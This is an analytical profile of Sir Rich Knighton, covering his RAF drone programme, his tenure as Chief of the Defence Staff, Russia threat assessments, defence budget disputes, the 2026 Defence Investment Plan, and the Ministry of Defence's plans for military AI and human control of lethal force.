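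Air Vice-Marshal Lincoln Taylor, the RAF's director of capability and programmes, signed the strategy and was responsible for it. Knighton's role was to back it publicly. When it was published, he said the RAF expected to have an operational capability "within the next year". In November 2024 he promised a useful aircraft by the end of the financial year, in March 2025.

The first one, StormShroud, arrived in April 2025, a few months after the strategy's target and only weeks after Knighton's. The ministry announced it in May. The RAF's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power* says it was delivered one year after the urgent requirement was approved. That is quick for a military aircraft. The RAF saved time by starting with the Tekever AR3, a drone that had already flown in Ukraine, and fitting it with a Leonardo radar jammer. Small teams from 216 Squadron launch it from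 the ground, and it disrupts enemy radars so that Typhoons and F-35s are harder to find and shoot down.

StormShroud, which Knighton called "a seminal moment for the RAF", was a modest beginning. It supports crewed jets by jamming, and larger aircraft were planned for 2030. In July 2025, Defence Equipment & Support (2025) published a notice to begin discussions with companies about the next purchases.

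Under the strategy, the RAF also wanted these aircraft to carry out tasks "without continuous human control" and to recognise targets automatically. A person would still assign the tasks, and remote operators would supervise a growing number of aircraft at once. These arrangements do not settle whether a person must approve each attack, and Taylor acknowledged in the foreword that the RAF still had to resolve the debate over ethical and legal use.

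In his speeches as Chief of the Air Staff, Knighton discussed AI mainly as a way to plan faster. The RAF traditionally took 72 hours to prepare the order that assigns aircraft to missions. In his November 2024 lecture, he said AI tools from the RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office would make this much quicker. Later, as Chief of the Defence Staff, he spoke more directly about human involvement.

The government announced his selection as Chief of the Defence Staff in June 2025. It chose Air Marshal Harv Smyth to succeed him at the RAF. Smyth had been a front-line Harrier pilot for 15 years and, according to the RAF, had flown hundreds of operational missions, including over Iraq and Afghanistan.

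## Chief of the Defence Staff since September 2025

The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced Knighton's selection on 27 June 2025 in *Air Chief Marshal Sir Rich Knighton KCB ADC FREng appointed*, praising him for "championing a culture of innovation and excellence" in the RAF. John Healey, the Defence Secretary, expected him to carry out much of the Strategic Defence Review, a plan for British defence up to 2035. Three outside reviewers had just finished the plan, and ministers had accepted all 62 of its recommendations.

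Knighton took over from Admiral Sir Tony Radakin on 2 September, at the end of Radakin's four-year term. He later said that they agreed on many matters of substance but had different styles, and that his WhatsApp messages would be shorter and fewer than Radakin's.

### Command of the service chiefs

Knighton was the first Chief of the Defence Staff to command the heads of the navy, army and air force, according to *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton takes over* (2025). He also heads the new Military Strategic Headquarters, which designs the forces and plans for war.

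Knighton told a House of Commons Defence Committee hearing on 12 January that the defence budget was about £62 billion that year (*The work of the Chief of Defence Staff*, 2026). Just under £40 billion of it went to the Military Strategic Headquarters, including the money for the four commands. He could now set priorities across all four, which the ministry's head office had struggled to do when he worked on equipment plans.

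He runs the ministry with three others. Jeremy Pocklington, the Permanent Secretary, is responsible for policy, and Madelaine McTernan for nuclear weapons and submarines. Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director, deals with industry. Knighton is accountable for the forces' readiness, but Pearce places the contracts for servicing their ships, tanks and aircraft.

Knighton described this arrangement to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee on 16 June 2026. Neither he nor the committee's members had yet had the chance to correct the transcript, *SDR implementation* (2026). Lord Robertson, who chaired the committee and had led the Strategic Defence Review, asked how the job differed from when Lord Houghton, also a committee member, was Chief of the Defence Staff. Houghton said he had had to use "charm and humour".

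The early benefits were modest. Knighton told MPs that the service chiefs spent more time together discussing strategy, and that he now reviewed each command's work every quarter. At both hearings he said he could not make full use of his new powers, such as moving money between the services, while the forces' plans cost more than their budget.

He also became responsible for standards of behaviour in all three services, having dealt with the Red Arrows case at the RAF. In January Michelle Scrogham, a Labour MP, asked whether he had completed new mandatory training for senior leaders on unacceptable behaviour. He did not know which course she meant and offered to write to her. In June he told peers that the ministry's survey of sexual behaviour showed it still had a problem.

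### The case for war readiness

Knighton discussed the Russian threat in his annual lecture at the Royal United Services Institute on 15 December 2025. He argued that nobody could know the exact risk of war, and that the important question was whether it was growing (*Chief of the Defence Staff speech*, 2025). British analysts rated the chance of a significant direct Russian attack on the United Kingdom as "remote", which he pointed out could mean up to 5 per cent. The forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of direct conflict between Russia and any NATO country before 2027 at 16 per cent.

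He judged the threat by Russia's capability and its intent. Russia had more than 1.1 million people in its armed forces and was spending over 7 per cent of its national income on them. Its troops had gained experience in Ukraine, and Ukraine's advantage in drones was narrowing. As evidence of intent, he cited the invasion of Ukraine and the Russian leadership's stated wish to divide and destroy NATO.

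Knighton gave stronger evidence of Russia's capability than of its intent. He called the invasion of Ukraine a strategic failure so far, because NATO had become larger and more united. In June he told peers that the war was tying Russia down and that Russia was losing more than 1,300 soldiers a day. He said NATO expected the risk to peak around 2030, though this did not mean Russia would certainly attack. His argument therefore depends heavily on what Russia does after the fighting in Ukraine ends.

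Knighton wanted the whole country to prepare, and warned that "more families will know what sacrifice for our nation means". He wanted more reservists, more factories and skilled workers, and infrastructure that could survive an attack. He had searched a new engineering report on Britain's ageing infrastructure for the word "defence" and found it 37 times, always in the phrase "flood defences".

He returned to the subject in February 2026 in an article he wrote with his German counterpart, Carsten Breuer. In April he spoke about a new government war book, a plan for moving the country from peace to war. On 5 June he told the BBC that this was the most dangerous period he had known, as Defence Online (2026) reported.

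In January Knighton told Mike Martin, a Liberal Democrat MP, that Britain did not yet have a complete national defence plan. The ministry had a military plan, called Op Arculus, but the government had no complete plan for mobilising the National Health Service in a major war. Knighton said this was because governments of all parties had given such work a low priority for decades.

By June the ministry was developing its war books and working out what reservists would do in them. Ministers had told the forces to practise calling up some former regulars during a NATO exercise in 2027, and Knighton planned war games with local emergency planners that summer. He admired a Dutch scheme that sends every 17-year-old a letter about the armed forces. His Dutch counterpart had told him the scheme had added 5,000 people to the Dutch forces in under two years.

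Some politicians thought Knighton was too cautious in public. Emma Lewell, a Labour MP, told him in January that an ordinary listener would have lost track of his explanation of the threat. He accepted the criticism but said that being too blunt risked scaremongering. Robertson, by contrast, said in July that people needed to be alarmed. Knighton's lecture was more accurate than a simple warning would have been, but gave households little idea of what to do.

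### Planning a force for Ukraine

Knighton was closely involved in planning the "coalition of the willing", a group of countries, led by Britain and France, prepared to send troops to Ukraine after a peace deal. He was in Paris in January 2026 when Britain, France and Ukraine signed a declaration on security guarantees.

He told MPs that the force would help Ukraine to rebuild its army and deter another Russian attack, with American support as a backstop. The ministry was spending a couple of hundred million pounds that financial year to prepare British troops. He did not know whether Russia would accept soldiers from NATO countries in Ukraine, and said there was plenty of evidence that it would not.

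Martin questioned whether the army was big enough. Press reports had suggested a British force of 7,500, which would require about 20,000 soldiers, counting those preparing to deploy and those recovering afterwards. He thought the army had only about 50,000 it could deploy, and asked which other commitment would suffer.

Knighton would not discuss numbers because, he said, "anything I say will just make Putin wiser". He was confident that Britain could meet the requirement in the short term, but accepted that it could not do everything everywhere at once. He had good reason to keep the numbers secret before a deal, but without them MPs could not judge whether the force would weaken Britain's contribution to NATO, including its troops in Estonia.

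### The January dispute over "cuts"

The Strategic Defence Review set out what the forces should become, and the Defence Investment Plan was supposed to show how the ministry would pay for the changes. The government had promised the plan for autumn 2025, but it was still unfinished when Knighton appeared before MPs in January 2026, and he could not give a date for it.

Newspapers had reported that Knighton and other military leaders had warned Starmer of a £28 billion shortfall. Knighton confirmed that they had met the Prime Minister in December and discussed the plan, but said the papers for the meeting were secret and called the reported figure "speculation". The size of any gap depended on decisions that ministers had not yet made, such as how much to keep in reserve and how quickly to buy new equipment.

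Derek Twigg, a Labour MP and former defence minister, kept asking whether the ministry could avoid a shortfall without cutting or delaying programmes. Knighton eventually restated the question as whether the ministry could afford everything in the existing programme and all the additions in the review, and said "the answer is no". When Twigg described this as making cuts, Knighton told him not to put words in his mouth.

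Knighton had a point about the additions, because the ministry could introduce them more slowly without cancelling anything. But he had also agreed that reducing existing programmes was an option, so Twigg's word fairly described something the ministry was considering, even if ministers had not chosen it. Knighton also said the ministry was forecasting that it would overspend that year unless it made changes or received more money, although he described this as normal.

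MPs also asked why the review had not settled these questions. Knighton said the reviewers had not been asked for a detailed, costed programme, so the ministry had to do that work afterwards. General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the reviewers, later insisted that they had produced a costed ten-year plan. He said the ministry had found by August 2025 that it was about £24 billion short over the first four years, partly because it had added commitments and brought others forward. His figure suggests that the newspapers had the scale of the shortfall about right, though it does not confirm the £28 billion they reported.

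### The June warning about training and operations

Healey resigned as Defence Secretary in June 2026. He had wanted defence spending to reach 3 per cent of national income by 2030, and wrote in his resignation letter that the proposed settlement would bring it to only 2.68 per cent. Days later, Knighton gave his evidence to the House of Lords committee.

Knighton told peers that he was most worried about resource spending, which pays for day-to-day activity such as training, fuel and operations, while capital spending pays for equipment and buildings. Without more resource funding, he said, "we will have to dial back our activities", including exercises and operations. He added that ministers had yet to decide. *Trouble in Whitehall* (Greet, 2026) reported his comments as a warning of operational cutbacks.

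He explained the problem with three ratios.

| Period | Resource spending | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 years ago | 80% | 20% |
| 2026 | 60% | 40% |
| Early 2030s, as projected | 50% | 50% |

Recent increases in the defence budget had gone largely to capital spending, while running costs had risen. Aviation fuel cost 88 per cent more than a year before. The ministry cannot easily reduce running costs by delaying a ship or an aircraft, so it has to find savings mainly in exercises, training and operations.

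Resource spending could rise even as its share falls, because the whole budget is growing. But a rough calculation shows why Knighton was concerned. Sixty per cent of £62 billion is about £37 billion. If the budget reached £80 billion and were split evenly, resource spending would be £40 billion. Several years of ordinary inflation would use up that increase, and the forces would have more new equipment to operate.

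In January he had sounded more reassuring. Jesse Norman, a Conservative MP, asked him to confirm that every service would have more resource money for readiness. Knighton did not answer the question about resource money, but said that the total defence budget would be about £11 billion higher in 2027 and that some of this would come to his headquarters.

Knighton told peers that Britain needed to spend 3.5 per cent of national income on defence to meet its NATO targets and carry out the review. He agreed with Robertson that this would cost an extra £36 billion a year. He did not think Britain could increase spending that much immediately, because industry needed time to expand, but he wanted a clear path towards it. He avoided criticising the government's pace and said his job was to give ministers honest advice in private.

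### The Defence Investment Plan

The government published the Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026. According to *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the plan provided £298 billion over four years, £15 billion more than the previous year's spending review. Annual spending would reach almost £80 billion by 2029, or 2.7 per cent of national income, only slightly above the 2.68 per cent Healey had objected to.

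The largest item was more than £63 billion for nuclear weapons and submarines. The plan also included £11 billion for munitions and other weapons, more than £8 billion for the new combat aircraft, and over £5 billion for drones. Another £790 million was for air and missile defence, including new radars and better command and control. Knighton had listed both among his top priorities when he was head of the RAF.

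It is unclear whether the plan met his main concern. More munitions should improve readiness, but the government's headline items were nearly all equipment, weapons and buildings, and did not show how much extra money there would be for training, fuel and operations. Tan Dhesi, the Labour chair of the Commons committee, complained that the plan did not separate the cost of buying equipment from the cost of supporting it.

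Robertson and Barrons assessed the plan on 7 July, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Defence Investment Plan* (2026). Both thought it followed their review and was moving in the right direction, but too slowly. Barrons called it "way better" than the old equipment plans. Starmer had said that Russia could attack NATO by 2030, but Barrons thought the plan would make British forces minimally ready only by about 2035.

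They also questioned the funding. Dhesi said that more than £10 billion of the £15 billion depended on efficiency savings and that almost £5 billion had to come from future Budgets. Robertson put the genuinely new money at about £11 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile, but the concern about savings is reasonable because, when Knighton managed its equipment programme, the ministry often counted on savings it had no firm plans to make.

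### Drones and crewed platforms

In June Baroness Blackstone, a member of the Lords committee, asked Knighton how much the ministry could save on conventional weapons. He did not expect huge savings from replacing existing forces with drones, because the forces were already so small that they needed to add to what they had. He thought the ministry could delay some future purchases to make room for new technology.

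He expected cheap drones to work alongside expensive crewed ships and aircraft, making them harder to destroy and more effective in attack. His example was an attack helicopter flying with a group of drones. In NATO experiments, this combination had succeeded in its missions much more often than either the helicopter or the drones alone. Knighton had discussed the work with the responsible NATO commander the evening before, but he gave the committee no success rates or test details.

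He also pointed out that Ukraine, which uses drones on a huge scale, was still asking Britain for Storm Shadow cruise missiles. The request supports his view that cheap weapons can't yet do everything, though it doesn't show how many crewed platforms Britain needs. Barrons told MPs that the army was aiming for a force in which only 20 per cent of equipment would be crewed. The rest would be equipment that commanders could accept losing or expected to use up.

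### Artificial intelligence

Knighton used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help him study his predecessors' lectures before he gave his own in December 2025. He made his fullest statement on AI the following June, in his *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). He said he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and secretly hoped that progress might slow. But he thought existing tools could transform warfare, and that the side that adopted them faster would win.

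Knighton was most interested in faster decisions. He said American planners had used Anthropic's Claude in their campaign against Iran to find and attack targets more quickly. He suggested that Russia might have destroyed more of Ukraine's air defences in 2022 with a similar tool. This is speculation, and six days later he gave peers another reason for Russia's failure, that it could not coordinate its air and land forces.

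In the speech he announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports directly to him. He limited it to four problems:

- combining intelligence from many sources
- mapping radio and radar signals on the battlefield
- automating military planning
- controlling swarms of drones

The taskforce could recruit outside the usual rules and sign contracts with fewer approvals. He said it had already sped up delivery of AI models for detecting underwater activity.

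The Defence Investment Plan gave the taskforce £100 million. Coulter reported on the technology news site Sifted that company founders and investors feared the ministry's slow purchasing would hold the taskforce back. The taskforce's special powers are meant to prevent this, but they cover only a small part of what the ministry buys. Companies can submit ideas through the page *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, although the ministry warns there that this is not a way to win a contract.

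Houghton was sceptical about a larger project, the digital targeting web, which will use AI to connect sensors with weapons across all the services. He told Knighton in June that the ministry had spent huge sums on its digital systems and made little progress. Knighton replied that existing tools had already increased the targeting capacity of the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs overseas operations, by 900 per cent. The officer in charge of the project had given him that figure, which measures how many targets staff can manage but not how accurately they choose them.

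Knighton said that humans would always be accountable for decisions to use lethal force and that the ministry would "not compromise on this". He also promised "context appropriate human involvement" in developing AI systems. These commitments do not specify whether a person must approve each attack, and neither does the RAF's strategy for uncrewed aircraft. He expected Britain's enemies to accept fewer limits, and wanted the West to control access to its most capable AI models.

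He also signed a letter to the whole ministry, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), with Healey and the department's other leaders. They encouraged everyone in defence to use AI and to take training in it within a year. They planned to include AI in all major exercises, make the most advanced models available for secret work as soon as possible, and develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for using AI.
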